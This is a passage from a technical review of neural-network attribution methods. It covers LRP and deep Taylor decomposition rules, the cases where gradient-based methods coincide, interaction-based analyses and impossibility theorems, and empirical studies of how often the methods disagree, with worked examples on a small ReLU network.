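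If every root lay in the input's linear region, the gradient at each root would match the gradient at the input. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.70% matched. LRP-0, the w² rule and the z+ rule also fell short of 100%. The share of valid roots may be lower than these percentages, because two separate regions can have the same gradient. For LRP-γ, 13.85% of the roots gave exactly the same network output as the input, so comparing the input with them cannot explain the output.

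Sixt and Landgraf tested only one small, untrained network, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that the rules always choose valid roots. They expect worse results in deeper networks, which have more linear regions, but they did not test this. They also did not measure how much the invalid roots distort the scores, so the 38.70% figure is not an error rate for heatmaps.

The test is also stricter than the expansion of a single neuron requires. The small network would fail the test at (2, 1) under the z+ rule, because the gradient is (2, −1) at the input and (0, 2) on the active side of the root. Yet the expansion of the first neuron is exact at that input. The mismatch becomes a problem when further layers make c change between the input and the root.

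### Other reasons for choosing a root

Defenders of the method can treat the derivation as a guide to designing rules rather than a proof that the rules are correct. The workshop paper *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* presents it this way. It starts with a decomposition that people regard as correct for a simple model, such as a single neuron, then restricts the possible inputs and adds layers while trying to stay as close as possible to the original decomposition.

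On this view, the invalid roots in deep networks are an approximation whose quality has to be tested. But the starting point is not unique either, since the w², z+ and zB rules give different attributions even for a single neuron. Sixt and Landgraf point out that deep Taylor decomposition has no uniqueness proof like the one for Shapley values.

Another option is to choose a rule to suit each layer, as composites do. A 2019 overview by Montavon and others also advised users to ask people what kind of explanation they find easiest to understand. Sixt and Landgraf object that this lets users pick any rule. A heatmap can be easy to understand and still misrepresent the network. They add that the composite rules of Kohlbrenner and colleagues rely on convolutional networks mixing little information between distant parts of an image.

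A more principled option is to learn the roots from data. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (2016), by Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, showed that different deep Taylor rules correspond to different assumptions about how the data arise. Suppose one input is a signal plus noise, x1 = s + n, and the other is the noise alone, x2 = n. A neuron that computes ReLU(x1 − x2) recovers the signal. If s = 3 and n = 5, the inputs are 8 and 5 and the neuron outputs 3. Gradient × input gives scores of 8 and −5, and the w² rule gives 1.5 to each input, even though x2 contains no signal and only serves to cancel the noise.

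Kindermans and colleagues estimated the signal's direction by regression, predicting each input from the neuron's output before the activation function. In this example, x1 rises by 1 on average for each unit of output, and x2 does not change if the noise is independent of the signal. The search direction is therefore (1, 0), the root is (5, 5), and the scores are 3 and 0. PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and others published in 2018, also learns its roots from data.

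This gives the root a justification that does not depend on Taylor's theorem, but it rests on a model of the data that may be wrong. The scores also have a slightly different meaning, since a score of 0 for x2 means that x2 carries no signal, although changing x2 would change the output. Learning the roots does not keep them in the correct linear region either. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that heatmaps from both PatternAttribution and the z+ rule were independent of the parameters of later layers. When Sixt and Landgraf re-ran a test with known object locations, they likewise saw no change in z+ heatmaps when explaining a wrong answer instead of the right one.

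Sixt and Landgraf see no way to repair the theory. They recommend methods with a simpler rationale, such as measuring how much information one can delete from an input without changing the output.

### A game played backward through the network

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) offers a foundation for gradients and LRP that does not use Taylor expansions. It builds on a 2025 proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a two-player game on the network's graph. Play starts at the output and moves toward the inputs. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues. If the player continues, one of the neuron's inputs is chosen at random, with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight. If that weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. Each step multiplies the weight of the route by the sum of the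 absolute values of the neuron's weights.

When both players choose optimally, they continue at active neurons and stop at inactive ones. The first theorem states that the gradient for an input is the total weight of the routes that reach it on the first player's turn, minus the total for the opponent's turn. In the small network at (2, 1), the output neuron has two weights of 1, so the first step multiplies the weight by 2 and leads to each hidden neuron with probability 1/2. The second hidden neuron is inactive, and routes through it end there. The first has weights of 2 and −1, so the next step multiplies by 3 and leads to x1 with probability 2/3 and to x2 with probability 1/3. This gives

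x1: 2 · 1/2 · 3 · 2/3 = 2

x2: −(2 · 1/2 · 3 · 1/3) = −1

In a second version of the game, the players choose the next input themselves, and their payoff includes a reward for random choices, whose strength is called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, they choose inputs in proportion to each input's contribution, with positive and negative contributions kept in separate streams. Weighting the streams by α and β reproduces every LRP-αβ rule, according to the second theorem. For the first hidden neuron, whose relevance is 3, the scores are 3α and −3β. A third theorem extends the game to the attention layers of transformers by holding the attention pattern fixed.

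The second theorem covers the rest of the αβ family, which Montavon and colleagues left as an open problem after deriving only the z+ rule from a Taylor expansion. However, it holds for all values of α and β. It supports scores of 3 and 0 just as well as scores of 6 and −3, so it cannot be used to determine which heatmap is correct.

The game also adds settings, such as temperature. If a neuron has positive contributions of 3 and 1, a temperature of 1 divides the positive stream 75% to 25%, a temperature of 0.5 divides it 90% to 10%, and a temperature of 2 divides it about 63% to 37%. One adapted αβ rule located objects better than all the baselines in a comparison on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. That result supports the rule for locating objects, but the theorems did not predict it.

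The routes contain more information than the heatmap, which keeps only their totals at the inputs. When *Playing the Network Backward* compared trained networks with randomised ones, the distributions of routes differed even where the heatmaps looked similar. The routes may therefore be more useful than the heatmap for checking whether two networks compute their outputs in the same way.

### A difference of two convex functions

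Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, instead rewrite the network before explaining it. They use the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

Applying this at every neuron turns a ReLU network into a difference, f = g − h. Both g and h are convex, and neither ever falls when an input rises, because all their weights are non-negative. For the small network with non-negative inputs, the two functions are

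g = max(2·x1, x2) + max(3·x2, 2·x1)

h = 2·x1 + x2

At (2, 1), g = 8 and h = 5, which gives the correct output of 3. The split also preserves information missing from the gradient of f. The second hidden neuron is inactive at this point, so it contributes nothing to f or its gradient. In g, it appears as max(3, 4), which shows that x1 outweighs x2 and keeps the neuron off.

The identity is exact, but different choices of g and h satisfy it and can give different heatmaps. For example, adding 10·x2 to both functions leaves f unchanged and keeps both convex and increasing, but it changes the gradient × input score of x2 for g alone from 0 to 10. Zimmermann and Loho's procedure produces one particular split from the network's weights. The theorem proves that this split reproduces f, not that it is preferable to others.

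Zimmermann and Loho also compute their heatmaps from a modified split rather than the exact one. Without subtraction inside g and h, activations and gradients grow very large in deep networks, so they rescale the activations and subtract part of the gradients. This preserves some of the pattern but not the original values. Some versions also use a simplified max-pooling rule that does not preserve convexity or monotonicity.

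Zimmermann and Loho tested these heatmaps on VGG-16 with ImageNet-S photographs. SplitCAM, which combines activations and modified gradients from the split network, scored best on localisation (placing relevance on the object), with 0.651 compared with 0.632 for guided backpropagation, the best baseline. The same setting scored 4.72 on selectivity, where lower is better, which was worse than random heatmaps at 3.57. SplitCAM at a different layer had the best selectivity, 2.73, but a localisation score of only 0.563. LayerCAM, an existing method that uses the original network, scored best on both pixel-flipping measures.

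## When must two methods agree, and when can they not?

Some attribution methods perform the same calculation on certain networks, although their derivations have little in common. Others must give different results when inputs interact, because they divide the joint effect differently.

### Four methods that coincide without biases

LRP-0 uses no derivatives, yet on ReLU networks it reduces to gradient × input, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, showed. The proof follows relevance through two layers. Let a_i be the activation of neuron i and w_ij the weight from neuron i to neuron j. Without biases, the contributions to an active neuron j add up to its activation a_j, so neuron i receives the fraction a_i·w_ij / a_j of its relevance. From a neuron k two layers up, neuron i receives

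R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / a_j) · (a_j·w_jk / a_k) · R_k

The activation a_j cancels. If k is the output neuron, its relevance R_k equals a_k, and these cancel too:

R_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij·w_jk

Only active neurons j contribute to this sum, because an inactive neuron receives no relevance. The chain rule gives the same sum for the gradient, since a ReLU has a slope of 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Terms cancel in the same way in further layers, so the score of an input is x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

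Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives the same scores. Shrinking the input toward zero switches no neuron on or off in such a network, so the gradient is constant along the line and its average equals the gradient at x. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a zero baseline gives these scores too.

The small network has no biases, so it can serve as a check. At the input (2, 1.5), LRP-0 passes 4 and −1.5 to the two inputs through the first hidden neuron, and −4 and 4.5 through the second. The totals are 0 and 3, which match the gradient there, (0, 2), multiplied elementwise by the input.

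These four methods are equivalent on such a network, so their agreement is not evidence that any of them is right, and a benchmark that includes all four counts the same method four times.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) extends the equality to LRP-ε, but the equality is exact only as ε shrinks to zero. It does not extend to the z+ rule, LRP-γ or LRP-αβ, which treat positive and negative contributions differently.

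### What biases and other activations change

Biases split the group, as the two equivalent networks from the DeepLIFT example show:

A: ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

B: ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Both output 1 at (3, 1). With a baseline of zero, the scores of x1 and x2 are as follows.

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP-0, bias in the denominator | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
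| LRP-0, bias left out | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

If the denominator includes the bias, it still equals the activation, and the cancellation works as before. LRP-0 then matches gradient × input on any ReLU network, but in this example the scores add up to 2 instead of the correct total of 1. Leaving the bias out makes the scores add up to 1, but LRP-0 then no longer matches gradient × input.

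With activation functions other than ReLU, LRP-0 and gradient × input can differ even in a network without biases. Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient × input with each activation function's slope replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. The slope and the ratio are equal for a ReLU. For tanh, which levels off at 1, an input of 2 gives a ratio of 0.48 but a slope of only 0.07. That ratio is the average slope between 0 and 2, so LRP-0 still matches DeepLIFT with a zero baseline in a tanh network without biases.

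The sigmoid function outputs 0.5 for an input of 0, so the ratio of its output to its input grows without limit as a positive input approaches 0. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP scores for sigmoid and softplus networks concentrated on a few inputs and were not meaningful.

### Every method on the small network

The next table collects the scores from the earlier sections for the input (2, 1), where f = 3. The baseline is (0, 0) unless the table gives another.

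| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Gradient × input, whole-network Taylor expansion, LRP-0, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 3.43 | −0.43 | 3 |
| z+ rule | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| w² rule | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| zB rule, inputs from 0 to 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley values, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT RevealCancel | 2 | 1 | 3 |
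| zB rule, inputs from 0 to 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Gradient averaged along a path that changes x2 first | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 3 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| Shapley values, missing inputs from random training examples | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley values, missing inputs from matching training examples | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| SmoothGrad, standard deviation 1 | 1.04 | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| SmoothGrad, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.41 | −0.13 | 1.28 |
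| Gradient, guided backpropagation | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The attributions in each of the first nine rows add up to the output, so checking the sum can't help us choose between them. The rows still differ on whether x2 raised or lowered the output and on which input mattered more.

Two methods can also give equal scores at one input by coincidence. The zB rule matches the Shapley values at (2, 1), but at (2, 1.5) it gives 1.97 and 1.03, while the Shapley values are 1.25 and 1.75. RevealCancel matches the Shapley values at both points because each hidden neuron receives one positive and one negative contribution. Averaging over the two orders of adding them is the Shapley calculation, and the output only sums the neurons.

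### Independent effects and interactions

Much of the disagreement comes from effects that depend on several inputs together. The simplest case is the function f = x1·x2 at (2, 3), where the output is 6 but would be 0 if either input were zero.

| Method, with zero as the baseline | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order Taylor expansion at zero | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 6 |
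| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 |

As at (1, 1), the Taylor expansion at zero leaves the whole output in the remainder. The partial derivatives at the input are 3 and 2, and multiplying them by the input values, 2 and 3, gives each input a score of 6. No pair of scores could predict the effect of every removal, because removing x1, removing x2 and removing both each lower the output by 6. Each score would have to be 6, and the two would also have to add up to 6. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they compared predict the effect of every such removal only if the model behaves linearly, in which case the methods all agree.

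Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, treat these differences as different ways of sharing out the terms of one Taylor expansion. They expand f around the baseline b to high order and sort the terms. Terms that contain only input i make up its independent effect, ψ(i). Terms that contain all the inputs of a set S, and no others, make up the interaction effect J(S). Apart from a remainder, which they assume is small,

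f(x) = f(b) + Σ ψ(i) + Σ J(S)

Each method's score for input i is then a weighted sum of these effects:

a_i = Σ_j w_ij·ψ(j) + Σ_S w_iS·J(S)

A ReLU network has no Taylor series across its creases, so Deng and colleagues reason about smooth approximations. However, they also proved that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that requires only the outputs for masked inputs. For two inputs it is

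J = f(x1, x2) − f(x1, b2) − f(b1, x2) + f(b1, b2)

In the small network at (2, 1), x1 alone produces 4, x2 alone produces 3, and both together produce 3. The independent effects are 4 and 3, and the interaction is 3 − 4 − 3 + 0 = −4. The disagreements in the large table are largely about who bears this −4:

- Shapley values charge each input half of it, which gives 2 and 1.
- Occlusion charges each input all of it, which gives 0 and −1.
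- Integrated gradients charges all of it to x2, which gives 4 and −1.

The general formula rules out very little by itself. Any two scores that add up to 3 correspond to some division of the −4, so one can always find weights that fit after the fact. A result is informative only when the method's weights follow a fixed rule.

Shapley values give every member of S an equal share of J(S). Shapley's conditions require this, by an argument that Sarpong and Commey outline. Any game is a sum of interactions, each of which is a game with value J(S) when all the members of S are present and zero otherwise. The members of S are interchangeable in that game, so they must receive equal shares, and players outside S receive nothing.

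Integrated gradients divides each Taylor term among its inputs in proportion to their exponents. For the term x1²·x2·x3², it assigns 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, while Shapley values assign one third each. Deng and colleagues suggest that this can bias integrated gradients toward bright pixels. For example, the function x1²·x2 + x1·x2² is symmetric in its inputs, but at (1, 3) integrated gradients from zero assigns 5 to x1 and 7 to the larger input, x2, while Shapley values assign 6 to each.

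Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful division and list which of the fourteen methods violate each.

| Principle | Methods that violate it |
|---|---|
| The explained terms cover almost the whole expansion | Gradient × input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM |
| An effect goes only to the inputs that take part in it | Deep Taylor decomposition, LRP-αβ, occlusion of patches |
| The shares of each effect add up to that effect | Occlusion of single inputs or patches, prediction difference (occlusion averaged over replacement values) |

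Integrated gradients, expected gradients, Shapley values, DeepSHAP and both DeepLIFT rules satisfy all three principles. Deng and colleagues do not claim that this makes the methods ideal. Methods that satisfy the principles can still disagree, since both the 5 and 7 above and the 6 and 6 satisfy them.

Some of the conclusions depend on how the framework represents a method. It represents gradient × input by replacing f with a linear function that has the same slopes as f at the input. For x1·x2 at (2, 3), x1 and x2 each have an independent effect of 6 in the linear function but none in f. For methods that work backward through the network, the theorems cover only one layer, so DeepLIFT Rescale and integrated gradients have the same formula in the framework even though they give different scores for network B.

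The objection to deep Taylor decomposition is that its z+ rule assigns interactions among the inputs that lower a neuron's sum to the inputs that raise it. In a ReLU neuron without a positive bias, these interactions are zero when the baseline is zero, because any combination of the lowering inputs alone leaves the neuron off. The problem therefore doesn't arise in the kind of neuron for which Montavon and colleagues derived the rule.

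Deng and colleagues compared seven of their formulas with the methods' actual scores for models trained on handwritten digits. The average error was at most 0.16% for quadratic functions and 2.69% for a small sigmoid network. They used only first- and second-order terms, and their baseline was the input with random noise added. A black image is usually much further from the input, so higher-order terms may matter more with that baseline.

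### Scores for pairs of inputs

Second-order methods produce a table of scores for single inputs and pairs of inputs. Integrated Hessians does this by applying integrated gradients twice, which splits each input's score into contributions from all the inputs. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) generalises this method to any number of repetitions. The Shapley–Taylor index instead compares outputs with and without each pair. For x1·x2 at (2, 3), the methods give these results.

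| Method | x1 alone | x2 alone | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 + 1.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta-attribution of integrated gradients | 0 | 0 | 3 + 3 |

Each table adds up to 6, but integrated Hessians assigns half of the output to single inputs that do nothing on their own. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) calls this leakage. The paper's method, meta-attribution, avoids it by keeping one input in place and measuring how its score changes as the others are added.

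Meta-attributions also have a direction. For x1 + x1·x2² at (2, 3), the output is 20. When applied to integrated gradients, the method assigns 2 to x1 alone, 6 to the influence of x2 on the score of x1, and 12 to the influence of x1 on the score of x2. The last two values differ because integrated gradients splits the product term according to its exponents, as before, so the choice of first-order method still affects the result.

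In an ordinary ReLU network the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so integrated Hessians requires a smooth replacement for ReLU. The Shapley–Taylor index does not. In the small network at (2, 1), it gives 4 and 3 for the individual inputs and −4 for the pair. The negative score shows a conflict between the inputs that is not visible in first-order scores. The drawback is the number of pairs, which is about 1.26 billion for the pixels of a 224 by 224 image.

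### What one cannot infer from the scores

Even a user who settles on one method may not be able to learn what the model does near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know how the output responds when input j moves by at most δ and the other inputs stay fixed. The user has two candidate answers, such as "rising" and "falling", and must choose between them from the scores alone. Their impossibility theorem has four conditions:

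- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline, which may be one point or a whole dataset.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.
- **A baseline outside the interval:** input j can take every value within δ of its current one, and some of the baseline lies beyond that interval.
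- **A rich class of models:** the possible models include ones that show either candidate behaviour inside the interval and continue outside it in two linear pieces.

Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the first two conditions, and neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the last.

Let p be the probability of a correct answer that a decision rule can guarantee for every model of the first kind, and let q be the same for the second kind. The theorem is that p + q ≤ 1. "Random guessing" means ignoring the model and giving the first answer with a fixed probability. For example, a coin flip achieves p = q = 0.5, and always giving the first answer achieves p = 1 and q = 0. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that the scores mislead half the time in practice.

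Two functions of one input illustrate the proof:

u(x) = x/2

v(x) = 1.5·x − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

The functions u and v are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so every complete method with a baseline of zero gives x a score of 1 for both. At x = 2, however, u is rising and v is falling. A rule that outputs "rising" with probability r when the score is 1 is right with probability r for u and 1 − r for v, and these add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair exists for any score and any two local behaviours, because a model's graph can bend between the baseline and the interval where the local behaviour occurs. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

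The theorem does not cover methods that violate completeness or linearity, but those methods may still be unreliable. If the interval is small enough, the plain gradient is guaranteed to show correctly whether the output responds to the input. Integrated gradients and SHAP have no such guarantee, even on small intervals.

Like linear models, ReLU networks without biases are an exception to the theorem. They are not rich enough for it to apply, because they are linear along the straight line from zero to the input. In these networks, integrated gradients from zero equals gradient × input, so dividing a score by its nonzero input value gives the slope. Dividing a Shapley value by its input value doesn't always give the slope. In the small network at (2, 1), for example, x2 has a Shapley value of 1, but raising x2 lowers the output.

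Failures also occur outside specially built models. Bilodeau and colleagues also examined functions of the form a·x^n − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, a complete and linear method's score at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores revealed the direction of a change or the presence of a strong response. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than random guessing on tabular data, but no method did so on images, where the tests concerned single pixels.

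Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether a model responds to a small change in ten watermark pixels. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

The theorem applies to methods that satisfy its two requirements, and it would hold even if those methods all gave identical scores. Later summaries of it are looser. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and say this makes disagreement between methods unavoidable.

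*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a separate result with a similar name, proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear (linearly related). Its computer-checked proof uses the fact that different models can fit the data about equally well, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues ask what the scores reveal about one fixed model.

### Five choices behind a score

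Sarpong and Commey trace disagreement between methods to five built-in choices that users rarely see. The small network at (2, 1) has an example of each.

| Choice | Question | Effect on the scores of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for an input to be missing? | Shapley values change from (1, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.75) if replacements must match the inputs that are present |
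| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Integrated gradients changes from (4, −1) to (0, 0) if the baseline is (0, 1) |
| Path | In what order do the inputs change? | Averaged gradients change from (4, −1) to (0, 3) if x2 changes first |
| Perturbation distribution | Which nearby inputs count? | SmoothGrad changes from (1.41, −0.13) to (1.04, 0.26) if the noise doubles |
| Conservation rule | How does each neuron divide its relevance? | LRP changes from (3, 0) to (6, −3) if α = 2 and β = 1 |

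Sarpong and Commey consider a heatmap incomplete without its settings, so they ask researchers to report all five choices along with the scores. Users can see from the list why methods differ, but not which choices to make.

Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, reaches a partly similar result from the opposite direction. Any method whose scores are additive, linear and continuous in the model can be written as a weighted average of marginal contributions. This covers SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME, which differ in the weights and in which contributions they average. Standard Grad-CAM is excluded because its final ReLU makes it nonlinear. For example, if two models have values of 2 and −3 at some position before the ReLU, their heatmaps show 2 and 0 there, which add up to 2. The sum of the models has a value of −1 before the ReLU, so its heatmap shows 0.

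The list of five leaves out two choices, how the network is built and which output to explain. DeepLIFT gives different scores for networks A and B even when every setting is the same. The output matters too. If an input adds 1 to the logit of every class, its score is 1 for any logit, but it has no effect on the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting the average over all classes from the weights of the last layer, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and makes the input's score zero.

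## How much do the methods agree on real predictions?

In the small network, the methods scored x2 between −3 and 3 at the input (2, 1). On trained models with many inputs, how much the methods disagree also depends on how one compares their lists of scores.

### Measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, based their measures on interviews with 25 data scientists at three technology and finance companies. All but one said that the raw scores of different methods are not directly comparable, so the measures use only the signs of the scores and their order by absolute size.

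Suppose two methods explain a model's decision on a loan application.

| Input | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 5 | 3 |
| Debt | −4 | 4 |
| Age | 3 | 1 |
| Credit history | 2 | 5 |
| Rent | 1 | 2 |

The top three inputs are salary, debt and age for method A, and credit history, debt and salary for method B.

- **Feature agreement** is the share of the top k inputs that both methods include. Salary and debt appear in both lists, so it is 2/3.
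- **Rank agreement** counts only shared inputs in the same position. Debt is second in both lists, so it is 1/3.
- **Sign agreement** counts only shared inputs with the same sign. Salary qualifies, so it is 1/3.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and the same sign, so it is 0.
- **Rank correlation** compares the two complete orders. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. Here it is 0.1.
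- **Pairwise rank agreement** is the share of all pairs of inputs that both methods put in the same order. Here it is 5 out of 10.

Some of these values would be high even by chance. Two random rankings of d inputs share k/d of their top k on average. For the top five of seven inputs, feature agreement averages 0.71 by chance and cannot fall below 0.6, whereas rank agreement averages only 0.14 by chance.

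### The disagreement study

Of the 25 interviewees, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. To measure how common such disagreement is, Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

They used two tables of personal data. COMPAS describes 4,937 criminal defendants with seven inputs, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants with 20. The models for these tables included logistic regression and a neural network. For text, they trained an LSTM to sort news sentences by topic, and for images they used ResNet-18 on 1,449 photographs. They chose sample sizes large enough that increasing them further did not change the scores significantly, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

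For the COMPAS network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some defendants. For the news classifier, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. The sentences averaged about 44 words, so random rankings would give a rank agreement of about 0.02.

Agreement varied most on images. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each image, while the gradient methods scored single pixels, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the methods themselves. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' study for median rank correlations below 0.5, but Krishna and colleagues give no such overall figure, and a single median would hide this variation.

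Krishna and colleagues suggest that the methods may disagree more as the number of inputs grows. But they saw no drastic change across four tables with between 7 and 128 inputs, except that LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest table.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to another 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. In 68% of the responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This is not an estimate for typical predictions, because they give conflicting accounts of how they chose the examples. According to the main text, the examples showed various levels of agreement, but according to the appendix, each had the highest rank correlation available for its pair of methods.

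When participants saw a conflict between methods, they answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. Otherwise they often preferred KernelSHAP, mainly because they thought SHAP suited tabular data or because they knew it better, which are reasons unrelated to the prediction being explained.

Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no clear procedure, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The study's headline figure of 86%, for practitioners who use rules of thumb or are unsure what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

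### Which pairs agree?

The theory explains most of the strong and weak pairs in the study.

| Methods | Data | Agreement | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | Tables | Strong | They are equal without biases if the baseline is zero |
| Gradient and SmoothGrad | Tables | Strong | SmoothGrad averages nearby gradients |
| Gradient and gradient × input | Tables | Weak | One measures sensitivity and the other contribution |
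| SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | Pixels | 0.001 | One measures sensitivity and the other contribution |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Image segments | 0.90 | Both fit a linear formula to outputs for altered images |

In logistic regression, gradient × input and integrated gradients from zero both multiply w_i·x_i by a factor that is the same for every input, so they always rank the inputs identically. The gradient ranks them by w_i alone, so it can disagree with both even here. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that gradient × input is integrated gradients with a single step, so in other networks these two methods stay close if the gradient changes little between the baseline and the input.

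*Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) compared LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and other methods on a benchmark with known contributions. For one test input, the scores from LRP-0, gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion each had a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.85 with the true contributions. Theory predicts the match between LRP-0 and gradient × input because the network used ReLU, but it does not require occlusion to agree with them. Deep Taylor decomposition returned no scores because it is defined only for positive outputs and the network's output was negative.

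Studies of text models conflict on which methods agree most. In Krishna and colleagues' news classifier, gradient methods agreed better with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), by contrast, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed most, and every pair that included integrated gradients or gradient × input was among those that agreed least. A ranking of method pairs from one text model may therefore not apply to another.

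Newer comparisons also find disagreement between methods that seem closely related. On images of malaria-infected blood cells, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, a variant that does not use gradients. Their heatmaps differed over large connected regions, which random noise would not produce. Transformers use attention weights to combine information from different tokens. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that, in text classifiers, scores based on these weights can differ from the Shapley values of the same tokens.

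### What remains after matching the settings

Much of this disagreement is expected, because some methods measure sensitivity and others measure contribution. For example, according to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, LRP is better suited to checking which variables a network relies on than to finding out how unstable the modelled system is.

Methods that use different baselines are also expected to disagree. Suppose an input averages 10 and adds its own value to the output. For three people with values of 9, 10 and 11, a baseline of zero gives scores of 9, 10 and 11, while a baseline of 10 gives −1, 0 and 1. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly across people, but for the person with a value of 10, the input could rank first among that person's inputs with one baseline and last with the other.

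Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, found that, apart from the plain gradient methods, the methods' scores for each input correlated highly across defendants in the COMPAS data. However, these methods ranked the inputs differently for individual defendants.

They then trained 200 networks per setting on simulated tables in which they knew each input's effect. When they standardised the inputs to have an average of zero, LRP-0, LRP-ε, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the Shapley approximations mostly agreed. LRP-0 did worse on nonlinear effects. LRP-αβ, the family that includes the z+ rule, was sometimes no better than guessing. However, many of the simulated inputs were negative, and the z+ rule matches deep Taylor decomposition only for non-negative inputs.

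Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement. But the outputs in their simulations were sums of separate effects, with no interactions or correlations between inputs. Interactions can make methods disagree even when the baselines match, so the simulations leave out one of the main causes of disagreement besides different baselines.

Agreement also depends on the layer at which the methods are applied. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared how well methods locate objects with the image network VGG19. At the input layer, the localization scores of activation-based methods, such as Grad-CAM, correlated poorly with those of other methods. At the final layer, all the methods' scores showed moderate to strong correlations. This is weaker evidence of agreement than a direct comparison of heatmaps,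 because two methods can locate objects equally well with different heatmaps.

Methods can also agree at a coarse level but disagree at a finer one. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP on a network that analyses sleep recordings. The two methods ranked the recording channels almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, but even within the most important channels they agreed only moderately on which moments mattered.

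### A protocol for investigating a conflict

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for finding out what a disagreement means:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as pixels or segments.
2. Compare their baselines and the way they represent missing inputs.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with many more samples or steps.
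4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps do not explain it.

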